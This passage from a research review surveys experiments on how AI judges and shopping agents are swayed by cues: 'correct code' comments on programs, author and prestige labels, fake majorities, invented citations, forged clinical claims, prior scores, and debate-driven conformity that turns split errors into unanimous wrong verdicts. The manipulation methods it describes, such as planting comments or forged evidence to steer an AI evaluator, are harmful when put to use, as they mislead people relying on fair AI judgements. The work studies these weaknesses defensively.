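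The expert comment had a weaker effect. With it, GPT-4o rejected 59.0% of incorrect Java programs instead of 63.3%, but the comment did not shift Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments in a consistent direction. Writing "correct code" at the top had a much larger effect than claiming expertise. With that comment, Llama-3.1-70B accepted 83.3% of correct Python programs instead of 49.0%, and rejected 58.1% of incorrect ones instead of 83.5%.

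These comments mostly change how lenient the judge is. They cannot help the judge tell good programs from bad ones, because the experimenters put the same kinds of comment on both. Llama's overall accuracy went up only because it had been rejecting too many correct programs. Despite that gain, the comments still help people who submit bad programs, and honest beginners with good programs are still at a disadvantage.

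Moon and colleagues also had Gemini-2.0-Flash write test cases before it gave a verdict. This reduced the average effect of their six manipulations on its accuracy from 8.4 to 4.1 points for incorrect programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 points for correct ones. But it also lowered accuracy on the unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.75%, a larger change than either reduction.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) used pairs of programs in which one was known to be better. They attached notes that favoured one program, for instance by describing it as following a standard expert handbook and the other as taking an unconventional approach. They tested two small Qwen models and a GPT-based model as judges of code writing, code repair and test writing. Several of the twelve kinds of note raised the judges' accuracy when they favoured the better program and lowered it sharply when they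 favoured the worse one.

### Prestige in legal cases

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, looked for a halo effect, in which prestige influences an unrelated judgement. Liu wrote three short legal cases and changed only the prestige of one party. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, ChatGPT 5 Instant and ChatGPT 5 Thinking. Each model judged each version until it had given ten usable answers or made 30 attempts.

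In the case closest to an author label, an expert witness from either Yale or Ohio State testified that a defendant was mentally fit to stand trial. The model then rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10. The affiliation changed the average rating by 0.1 to 0.6 points, compared with about 1.5 points in earlier research on people. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers.

Occupation had mixed effects. DeepSeek gave a doctor who had stolen from patients an average sentence of 3.14 years and a receptionist 2.08 years, a larger gap than the eight months found when people did the sentencing. In the three other models that answered, the gap was about three months or less, and two of them gave the receptionist the longer sentence.

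The largest effect came from a company's prestige. In a discrimination case, the models awarded employees 1.6 to 3.1 times as much against a prestigious firm as against an ordinary one, while the human benchmark was 3 times. But the difference might reflect an assumption that prestigious firms pay higher salaries, which would make larger awards for lost earnings sensible.

Ten runs are also too few for awards that vary this much. Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The $325 million award must have been against the prestigious firm, because all ten awards against the ordinary firm total only $243 million. Without that run, Gemini's ratio falls from 3.1 to about 1.9. And since each kind of prestige had only one case, we can't tell whether the results would hold for another witness or lawsuit.

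### Newer judges

Newer models have replaced almost all of the judges described so far, and nobody appears to have published an exact repeat of the pairwise swap on late-2026 models. Two related experiments from 2026 suggest that author labels still affect judges' verdicts.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To rule out writing style as a clue, they had each model judge sets of 20 story ingredients that it or another model had picked from a fixed list. The prompt described each set as either the judge's own selection or another language model's. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The true source of the selection made a difference of only 0.02 points, though the researchers had matched the sets on the judge's own blind scores.

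Those blind scores also show which label changed the judges' scores, which swapping the labels alone cannot. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 for sets labelled as its "own" and barely changed them for the others. GPT-5.5 did not change its scores for its "own" sets but lowered them by 0.34 for the others. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for their "own" sets and lowered them for the others. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

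In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon as judges. They scored the writing in four unpublished documents from 0 to 10, and only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". Popov repeated every combination 152 times, which was enough to detect very small effects. An AI name lowered the average score by 0.09 with GPT and 0.20 with Gemini, and raised it by 0.12 with Claude, compared with filenames that named Sergey or nobody. In a second experiment on 90 AI-written texts, all three judges scored files with an AI name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files with a human name.

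These averages are tiny, but the effects on single documents were larger. Changing the filename moved one document's average score by up to 0.39 points with GPT, 0.68 with Gemini and 0.85 with Claude. Gemini scored files from "Chen" only 0.05 points below files from "Sergey" on average, because a bonus of 0.24 on an economics answer partly offset a penalty of 0.35 on a book extract.

The effect of a label also depends on how it reaches the judge. When Popov put the filename in the prompt, naming Claude as the author raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score for the economics answer from 3.56 to 4.25. When the model opened the same text as an uploaded file, the same name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. A label test therefore needs to deliver the work to the judge in the same way as the system being tested.

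## Standard bias tests on judges of 2024 and 2026

The label experiments above each used their own texts, cues and prompts, so they can't show whether judges have become harder to sway. To find that out, old and new judges have to take the same test. One candidate is CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), a set of twelve tests that Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) published in *Justice or Prejudice?*

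Three of the tests concern social metadata. In each, the judge sees a question and two answers, one of which is already labelled as better. The majority test adds a sentence such as "90% believe that R1 is better", where R1 is one of the answers. In the citation test, GPT-4-Turbo invents a source for an answer, which can be a book with a page number, a web address or a quotation from a famous person. The name test replaces "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with the names of a famous model and a lesser one.

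Ye and colleagues tested six judges and calculated two figures for each. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is added. The consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the judge simply gets the original prompt again. These were the percentages of unchanged verdicts:

| Judge | Same prompt again | Claimed majority | Invented citation | Model names |
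|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6 | 68.8 | 66.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6 | 63.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 86.8 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 69.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| Claude-3.5 | 91.5 | 61.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2 | 90.4 | 71.0 | 77.9 | 87.7 |

Claims about what most people thought changed more verdicts than the other two cues for every judge except ChatGPT and GPT-4o. Claude-3.5, which resisted most other biases well, changed 39% of its verdicts when told the majority opinion, compared with 8.5% when simply asked again. Model names had little effect, and GPT-4-Turbo changed as many verdicts when asked again as when it saw the names. These comparisons are rough because the figures for repeated questions cover all 439 questions in the set, while the majority and citation tests used only 150.

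The released data also had two faults. The better answer always came first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would look accurate. Most of the citations were also attached to the wrong answers.

### The 2026 rerun

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) fixed both faults when they repeated nine of the tests in October 2026 for *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* They shuffled the answers so that the better one came first half the time, and had GPT-4-Turbo write new citations. They also sent every original prompt twice to measure how often each judge's verdict changed by chance.

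Their LLM judges from 2024 were GPT-3.5 Turbo (the "ChatGPT" of the original tests) and GPT-4o. Those from 2026 were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text. Most are language models that developers have retrained to do this. Typed decision models are attractive as judges because a typical 2026 LLM judge costs 37 times as much and takes six times as long.

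In the majority test, the claimed majority (60, 70, 80 or 90% of people) always preferred the worse answer. In the name test, the worse answer was labelled as coming from a strong model such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.5, and the better answer as coming from an old one such as Llama-2-7B. Lukassen and colleagues added citations to the worse answer and to the better answer in turn. The prompt included instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers and the assistants' names, but no warning about majorities or citations.

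### Excess and the 5-point threshold

To allow for chance, Lukassen and colleagues measure the excess, the share of verdicts changed by a cue minus the share changed by merely asking again:

excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

The excess can slightly understate a cue's effect. Suppose a judge changes 10 verdicts in 100 by chance, and a cue on its own would change 20. Chance will reverse about 2 of those 20 and change about 8 of the other 80. The tester sees about 26 changes, subtracts the 10 expected by chance, and gets an excess of 16 instead of 20.

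Because a real effect can be too small to matter, Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess lies above 5 verdicts in 100. If the interval includes 5, they call the result unclear. The threshold makes a big difference for decision models, most of which almost never change a verdict by chance. In the eleven tests where a verdict should stay the same, 81 of the 88 results for these models were statistically significant, but only 43 counted as biases.

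### Which judges still follow the crowd

This table shows the excess per 100 verdicts, with its 95% interval. Bold figures count as biases under the 5-point rule. Where an interval appears to start at exactly 5, the rule applies to the unrounded figure.

| Judge | Majority prefers worse answer | Famous name on worse answer | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
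| *LLM judges, 2024* | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | **15** [11, 18] | **10** [7, 13] | **13** [8, 18] | 7 [2, 11] |
| GPT-4o | 3 [1, 5] | 6 [3, 9] | **12** [7, 18] | **14** [8, 20] |
| *LLM judges, 2026* | | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 [0, 2] | 2 [0, 3] | **32** [25, 40] | **29** [21, 36] |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 [4, 9] | 2 [0, 4] | **14** [8, 20] | **31** [23, 39] |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 [4, 7] | 1 [−1, 3] | 9 [2, 15] | **35** [27, 42] |
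| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 [3, 9] | 1 [−2, 4] | 12 [4, 19] | **29** [21, 37] |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 [1, 6] | 6 [3, 10] | **12** [6, 19] | **26** [18, 35] |
| *Decision models* | | | | |
| Jev 1.13 | **20** [16, 24] | 2 [0, 4] | **12** [8, 17] | **29** [22, 36] |
| Kev 4B | **19** [16, 22] | **15** [12, 18] | **15** [11, 20] | **22** [17, 28] |
| Tev1 4B | 4 [3, 6] | **21** [17, 25] | **15** [10, 20] | **23** [17, 30] |
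| Solar Decide | 3 [0, 6] | 8 [4, 12] | 8 [3, 14] | **12** [6, 18] |
| D1 | 7 [5, 9] | **8** [5, 11] | **18** [12, 24] | **30** [23, 37] |
| Perplexity Decider | **26** [22, 30] | 4 [3, 6] | **16** [11, 22] | **38** [31, 46] |
| Clef | **27** [23, 31] | 5 [3, 8] | **17** [11, 23] | **34** [27, 41] |
| Clef Flash | **12** [9, 15] | 7 [5, 10] | **12** [7, 16] | 8 [5, 11] |

By this rule, claimed majorities and famous names bias none of the 2026 LLM judges. Claimed majorities bias five of the eight decision models, and famous names bias three.

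These results are good news about the newer LLM judges, but majorities still had a statistically significant effect on all of them except GPT-6.1 Sol. If the threshold for bias were 2 points instead of 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B would all count as biased. The name test included an instruction to ignore names, so it doesn't show how these judges behave without one.

It is also unclear how much judges have improved since 2024. GPT-4o passes the majority test in the rerun with an excess of 3, but the original paper's rates give an excess of about 13. Lukassen and colleagues ran the new test at temperature 0, which limits random variation, while Ye and colleagues used 0.7. The rerun also shuffled the answers and used all 439 questions. Any of these changes could explain the difference, so comparing a 2024 figure from the original paper with a 2026 figure from the rerun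 would be a mistake. Within the rerun, only GPT-3.5 Turbo is clearly worse than the new judges on majorities and names.

The decision models' bias toward majorities doesn't seem to come from the language models underneath. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, yet their excess is more than four times as large as Qwen's. One possible reason is that an LLM judge writes an explanation before its verdict. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 notes the claim that 90% of people prefer the other answer and dismisses it because popularity does not measure accuracy. A decision model has no opportunity to do this. But the retraining or the different request format could also be responsible, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

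Larger claimed majorities changed more verdicts. As the claimed majority rose from 60% to 90%, the share of verdicts that stayed the same fell from 87% to 80% for the median decision model and from 93% to 89% for the median 2026 LLM judge.

The decision models' probabilities show that most cues mainly change close calls. In all but two of the tests, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were the test that added a citation to the better answer and the test that rewrote answers in an emotional tone. Emotional tone was the strongest bias for most judges.

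A cue can also change the probability without changing the verdict. In the majority and citation tests, this happened on roughly a fifth of the prompts for the median decision model, with shifts of more than 0.10. A count of flipped verdicts would not include these shifts, but a developer who used the probability as a reward would pass them on to the model being trained.

Notes about an assistant's identity had little effect. Telling a judge that an assistant was female, Black or a refugee, for example, changed no more verdicts than telling it that the assistant was a software engineer. But these notes are so artificial that the result is weak evidence about bias against real authors.

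### When a citation counts against an answer

Citations still have a large effect, but its direction has changed. An invented citation made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose the answer that contained it. It made all five 2026 judges less likely to choose that answer, by 14 to 36 percentage points when it was the worse one and by 32 to 39 points when it was the better one. GPT-4o and all eight decision models also penalised citations.

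A citation's effect on accuracy depends on which answer has it. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the better answer 59% of the time without citations. Its accuracy rose to 94% when the worse answer had a citation and fell to 27% when the better answer had one. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 71%, 90% and 35%.

A benchmark that put citations only on worse answers would therefore make GPT-6.1 Sol look like an excellent judge, because it avoids the answer with the citation. If each pair had one citation, equally likely to be on either answer, its accuracy would average about 60%, almost the same as without citations. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy would fall from 74% to 61%.

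But a judge may be right to penalise an invented citation. One answer in the test says that the last step in a young bird's development is leaving the nest. GPT-4-Turbo supported this with an invented quotation from Nelson Mandela, supposedly from a 1994 interview about independence and growth. A careful human judge would probably also mark the answer down for that. The dataset still uses the better-or-worse label the answer had before the quotation was added, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable verdicts on a changed answer.

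The differences between citation types fit this explanation. When the better answer carried a citation, the median 2026 LLM judge changed 41% of its verdicts if the citation was a quotation, 40% if it was a book and 31% if it was a web address. Attributing a quotation to a celebrity is a bolder fabrication than adding a plausible address. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could settle this. Judges would be making a mistake if they penalised accurate references just as heavily.

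Citations are a harder case for blinding than the other two cues. Lukassen and colleagues advise developers to strip claimed majorities, popularity counts and model names when the task doesn't need them. But a citation is part of the work, and removing it would take away evidence that the judge may need to check.

### Citation counts and famous venues

"90% of people prefer Assistant B" is a crude imitation of popularity. In practice, AI judges are more likely to see numbers from a database. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) had eight models recommend one of ten computer science papers for a research question. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, along with its authors' affiliations and h-indices (an h-index of 20 means an author has 20 papers with at least 20 citations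 each).

The researchers then swapped this metadata between prestigious and obscure papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. One pair consisted of a paper with 767 citations from a leading conference and a paper with 60 citations from a minor journal. The swap changed 39.2% of recommendations overall. The rate ranged from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 and 24.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1, a small open model.

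Some of the changes in these figures are random, because Jinadu and colleagues ran each combination only once, at default settings that allow random variation. The totals are better evidence, because random changes shouldn't consistently favour one group of papers. The most prestigious papers received 52.1% of recommendations with their real metadata and 32.5% after the swap. The least prestigious group's share rose from 11.8% to 20.2%.

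The evidence that inflated metadata makes models favor a paper is much weaker. When the researchers gave middling papers elite affiliations and venues, high h-indices and three to five times as many citations, their share of recommendations rose only from 20.8% to 22.8%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the inflated papers slightly less often than random choice would.

In a pilot with three small models, venue and median author h-index influenced the models' choices more than citation counts did. The researchers' prestige score gave venue a weight of 0.35, h-index 0.29, citations 0.14 and affiliation 0.03. This ranking is tentative because all five measures together explained very little of which paper the models picked.

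Jinadu and colleagues call any change caused by metadata a bias, because the user asked for the most relevant paper. That is reasonable, since a citation count is weak evidence of relevance. But the experiment had no answer key, so it measures sensitivity to metadata rather than error.

### Ratings and sales claims

AI agents that shop for people make a similar choice, usually with star ratings and sales claims in view. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products on a shopping site. They varied prices and ratings and added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" Among 30 people who made the same kind of choice, a higher rating changed the chance of picking a product by 5 percentage points, and an added line by 9.9. The effects on AI agents were as large as 90 points.

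A large effect doesn't necessarily mean that an agent gives ratings much weight. If two products are nearly identical, an agent that always picks the one with the slightly higher rating will show an effect of 100 points, even if a small discount on the other product would change its choice. It may also be a better shopper than someone who overlooks the rating.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) get around this problem in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They show a model two matched products, add a claim to one, and raise that product's price until the model picks it only half the time. The extra price measures how much the claim is worth to the model. These are the results for headphones, as a percentage of the price:

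| Claim | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| #1 best-selling, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 1.5 |

At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always picked the product with an extra sentence, whether that sentence was neutral or the 10,000-customer claim. But the neutral sentence was worth only 2% of the price and the customer claim six times as much, a difference that a comparison at equal prices would have missed. The figures also depend on how sensitive each model is to price, so they are safer for comparing claims within one model than for ranking the models.

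GPT-4o also gave more weight to relevant endorsements. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth 1.9%, while one from suitable experts was worth 21.6%. For Jev, one of the decision models in the CALM rerun, the value of the 10,000-customer claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8% when Buecheler and colleagues sent the product details as structured data instead of text.

Instructions can change how much weight an agent gives to popularity. In a test with real Amazon sellers, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-Nano tended to favour high ratings. Telling it to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%.

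### Forged evidence

All of these claims are easy to invent. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested how forged evidence affects whether models recommend an unknown brand. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, review counts and descriptions. One product had a well-known brand name and the other nine had made-up names. The models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 trials.

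That preference was easy to overcome. On average, an unknown brand needed a rating only about 0.075 stars higher, or 1.6 times as many reviews, to win half the time. But the models differed widely. With the smallest rating advantage that Chu and Hou tested, the unknown brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude.

Chu and Hou then made the products identical again and added fake evidence to the unknown brand's description. Made-up clinical results raised its win rate from about 4% to 73%, equivalent to 0.17 of a star or 1.9 times as many reviews. Social proof, such as user testimonials, raised it to 51%. Claude was again the most resistant, with the unknown brand winning 55% of the time with clinical claims and 7% with social proof.

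Stronger claims did not always work better. As the clinical claims went from subtle to moderate to aggressive, the unknown brand's win rate with GPT-4o-mini rose from 15 to 69 to 93%. With Claude it rose from 14 to 55% and then fell to 9%. It also dropped with Claude, to 21%, when clinical claims were combined with social proof. Testing only the most blatant forged claims would therefore make Claude seem nearly immune.

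Forgery also becomes less useful as more sellers try it. The well-known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8% when one unknown brand used clinical claims, but recovered to 93.8% when all nine did. The claims no longer distinguished one product from another, so the models went back to recommending the well-known brand.

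## Experiments that show the judge other scores and opinions

An AI judge has more reason to trust another judge's score than a sales claim. But seeing the score can also cause anchoring, where an estimate shifts toward a number seen earlier. In an experiment on people, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked participants what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical guess was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

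### Random earlier scores

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether AI judges do the same. They had GPT-5.2 write one answer to each of 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They wanted competent but unexceptional answers, and replaced any that turned out uniformly excellent or poor. Eight judges then scored each answer from 0 to 5 with one of three prompts:

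- no metadata
- a revision note, which said only that the answer was a revision
- a score note, which added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score

The prior score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, so it was always below the acceptance cutoff of 4.0. The judges weren't told it was random. Each judge scored each answer 100 times with each prompt at each of four randomness settings. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score.

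This table compares the score note with no metadata:

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
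| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though two of the drops were tiny. The intervals show how much each result depends on the choice of tasks. Claude's interval is wide because the score note affected some answers far more than others. The 192,000 evaluations don't remove this uncertainty because they all concern the same 20 texts.

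The drop in a judge's average score was a poor predictor of the drop in its acceptance rate. Gemma's average score fell by only 0.07, but its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B's average score fell more than three times as much, but its acceptance rate fell by only 3.1 points.

Scores for code review moved least, by an average of 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual answers. Being able to check the work doesn't seem to explain why judges resisted anchoring on code review, because factual answers can also be checked and their scores moved most.

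Some answers scored close to 5 without metadata, so their scores had little room to rise. This doesn't explain the whole effect. Among the 60 combinations of judge and task with an average between 3 and 4.5, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that the score note lowered the average in 50. But they never tested a high prior score, so the experiment doesn't show whether an undeserved 4.8 would inflate the next score.

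### Does the size of the score matter?

If judges averaged the prior score with their own, a prior score of 1.0 should lower their final score more than one of 3.9 would. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing. The piece's average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the score note.

Without metadata, GPT-4.1 assigned a probability of 93% to "5" and 7% to "4" as the first digit of its score. With the score note, the probability of "4" rose to practically 100%, whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. This suggests that the presence of a low score mattered more than its size.

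The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the first digit is a crude measure. An average of 4.36 with "4" as the first digit means that GPT-4.1 was using decimals, so a rise from 4.2 to 4.5 as the prior score rose would not have changed the first digit. The pattern also appeared only partly in Llama-3.2-3B, and two larger Llama models hardly reacted to the note.

GPT-4.1 also behaved differently on a summary that Kapetanovic and colleagues used to test remedies. With the ordinary prompt, its average score was 4.25 without metadata and 3.82 with the score note, and each extra point in the prior score raised its own score by about 0.27. A judge that took a weighted average, with 27% of the weight on the prior score and 73% on its own reading, would have averaged 3.77, which is close to the observed 3.82. So the size of the prior score did matter on this text, but we can't infer from either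 result how judges usually behave.

The design also can't isolate the effect of the numerical score. The score note has a different layout from the revision note and includes an attempt number, and a judge might be harsher on a fourth attempt whatever the earlier score was. Any score below 4.0 also implies that an earlier judge rejected the work, which could explain why 1.0 and 3.9 sometimes have the same effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating these effects would require a matched note with an irrelevant number.

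### Wrong labels on real messages

The same researchers also tested earlier verdicts on 441 real messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. An older classifier built on Llama-3-8B had got 222 wrong and 219 right.

GPT-4.1 judged the 222 misclassified messages again. It corrected 21.6% of them with no metadata and 23.0% with a revision note, but only 11.3% when it saw the classifier's wrong label. When the researchers showed it a randomly chosen wrong label on the other 219 messages, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

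This is stronger evidence of harm than the random scores, because the messages have known answers. But GPT-4.1 saw only wrong labels, while the real classifier was right about half the time. When it saw the wrong labels, GPT-4.1 corrected 23 fewer of the 222 messages. Seeing the correct labels for the other 219 messages would have offset that loss if it had raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on them from 76.3% to about 87%. Nobody ran that test, so we don't know whether hiding the classifier's labels would make GPT-4.1 more accurate overall.

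Even when GPT-4.1 did not see the classifier's label, its verdicts were far from independent of the classifier's. It mislabeled 174 of the 222 messages, and in 146 of those cases it chose the same wrong label as the classifier.

### The same answer with and without the discussion

Guerra and colleagues showed judges what other people had supposedly said about a question. An AI agent first answered the question alone, then saw statements from six invented people and answered again. The six people either all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split three and three. Judges rated the agent's final answer from 1 to 5 twice, once blind and once with the six statements in the prompt.

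The statements changed the answers considerably. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a separate language model estimated the probability that each answer endorsed the chosen wrong claim. This probability averaged 14% when the agent saw no statements, 33% when it saw six wrong peers, and 9% when it saw six correct ones. Giving one of the six wrong peers a title such as "research director" raised the average from 26% to 40%.

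To measure the change in judging, Guerra and colleagues estimated a sensitivity parameter, γ (gamma), for each judge. It describes how the rating of an unchanged answer moves when the judge can see the peers. If γ is positive, visible peers raise the rating when they are all correct and lower it when they are all wrong. If γ is negative, they do the opposite. These are the estimates on TruthfulQA and two sets of academic and science questions:

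| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | not tested | not tested |

γ is measured in log-odds, not rating points. Suppose a blind judge has a 50% chance of giving an answer a 4 or 5. With Mistral's γ of 0.64, that chance rises to 65% if the judge sees six correct peers and falls to 35% if it sees six wrong ones. With Gemma's γ of −0.33, it falls to 42% with correct peers and rises to 58% with wrong ones.

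No single correction can fix judges that move in opposite directions, because an adjustment that cancelled Mistral's shift would make Gemma's worse. Qwen would need no adjustment on TruthfulQA and a large one on ARC-Challenge. Averaging the judges hides the problem, since the four small open models have an average γ of only 0.02 on TruthfulQA, which alone would suggest that the peers had almost no effect.

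γ compares the effect of correct peers with that of wrong ones. It doesn't measure conformity, because it doesn't account for whether the answer agrees with the peers. If six peers are wrong and the judge believes them, it should raise its rating of an answer that adopts their claim and lower its rating of one that resists it, and these changes could cancel out. γ could also be near zero for a judge that became harsher whenever it saw any discussion, since it would be harsher whether the peers were correct or wrong.

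The ratings were also unreliable, since the four open judges agreed only weakly even when blind, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance). The peers were templates rather than real agents with arguments, so a judge that reads an actual debate may react differently.

### Judges that discuss their verdicts

Some developers have judges talk to one another, hoping they will catch each other's mistakes. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion protects judges from being swayed by a claimed majority opinion. A judge scored two answers, a critic replied, and the judge could then revise its scores. The researchers encouraged the critic to disagree. They ran each debate with and without a sentence stating the majority opinion, like the one in CALM, and counted how often the judge reached the same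 verdict both times.

GPT-4o-mini debated another copy of itself about answers to MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. Before the debate, 74.6% of its verdicts were the same with and without the sentence. This fell to 66.7% after one round and was 70.4% after three. The first round lowered the figure for all nine pairings of judge and critic on both sets of questions, by 0.7 to 9.7 percentage points.

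Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but it may just make verdicts less stable. Their measure doesn't account for verdicts that would change if the same debate were run again, and consistency also fell when they changed other things, such as the order of the answers. A critic told to disagree could easily cause this instability.

They had better results with a meta-judge, which reads several finished judgments and picks one or writes its own. The meta-judge's consistency was usually within about 2 points of a single judge's. GPT-4o-mini improved slightly on MT-Bench, from 74.6% to 77.7%, when it wrote its own verdict after reading four judgments.

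*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) included the missing comparison with simply asking the judges again. Seven AI judges, each from a different company, decided whether computer programs were correct, first blind and then after seeing the other six verdicts with short excerpts of the reasoning. Shu could check every verdict by running the programs. Among the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the judges were unanimous on 39.5% before discussion and 95.2% after one round of it. The panel's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

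That looks like extreme conformity, and 96.3% of the changed verdicts did move towards the majority. But with only two possible verdicts, a dissenter who has second thoughts always joins the majority. Shu therefore repeated the second round with less information. These are the shares of the rise in unanimity that each version reproduced:

| What the judges saw before deciding again | Share of the rise |
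|---|---|
| Nothing from the other judges | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 69% |
| The real verdicts without reasoning | 91.5% |

Most of the convergence came from asking the judges to reconsider, but the other judges' verdicts also had some influence. When Shu showed the judges random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes went towards the random majority. The arguments added little, since unanimity was only 4.3 points higher with them than without them.

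Before the discussion, at least one judge dissented on two-thirds of the programs that the panel got wrong, so a person who reviewed only the split decisions could have found those errors. After three rounds, every wrong verdict was unanimous, and the same review would have found none of them. These figures probably describe the easier cases, because Shu had to drop 309 of the 600 programs after judges gave unreadable replies, and the dropped programs were much more likely to be close calls.

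Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found a similar pattern in small models that answered questions rather than judged answers. Three agents either debated or reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common when the agents debated. Compared with a simple vote, debate improved accuracy by only about one percentage point in two of the three models, and by less in the other.

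They also made the agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the answers that changed during debate had already changed at that point, compared with 22% when the agent reconsidered alone. The agent often wrote its reasons after it had already decided. A judge's explanation may therefore be a poor guide to whether its peers swayed it, as it was with author labels.

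### What an expert title does in a debate

Developers often give the agents in a debate roles such as "expert" or "supervisor". In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had an agent called "General Public" discuss two pieces of writing with an agent that had one of nine such titles. GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1 played both parts. The agents took turns for 12 messages, and the researchers privately asked the "General Public" agent for its scores along the way.

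The ordinary agent usually moved towards its partner's initial verdict. With DeepSeek R1 and a partner called "Expert", agreement on one set of 80 comparisons rose from 82.5% at the start to 95% by the end. Choi and colleagues found that expert titles and titles that suggest personal respect, such as "mentor", had more influence than formal positions such as "judge". For GPT-4o on the same 80 comparisons, agreement rose by about 7 points on average with the first two groups of titles and 3 points with formal positions, a difference of only three or four comparisons.

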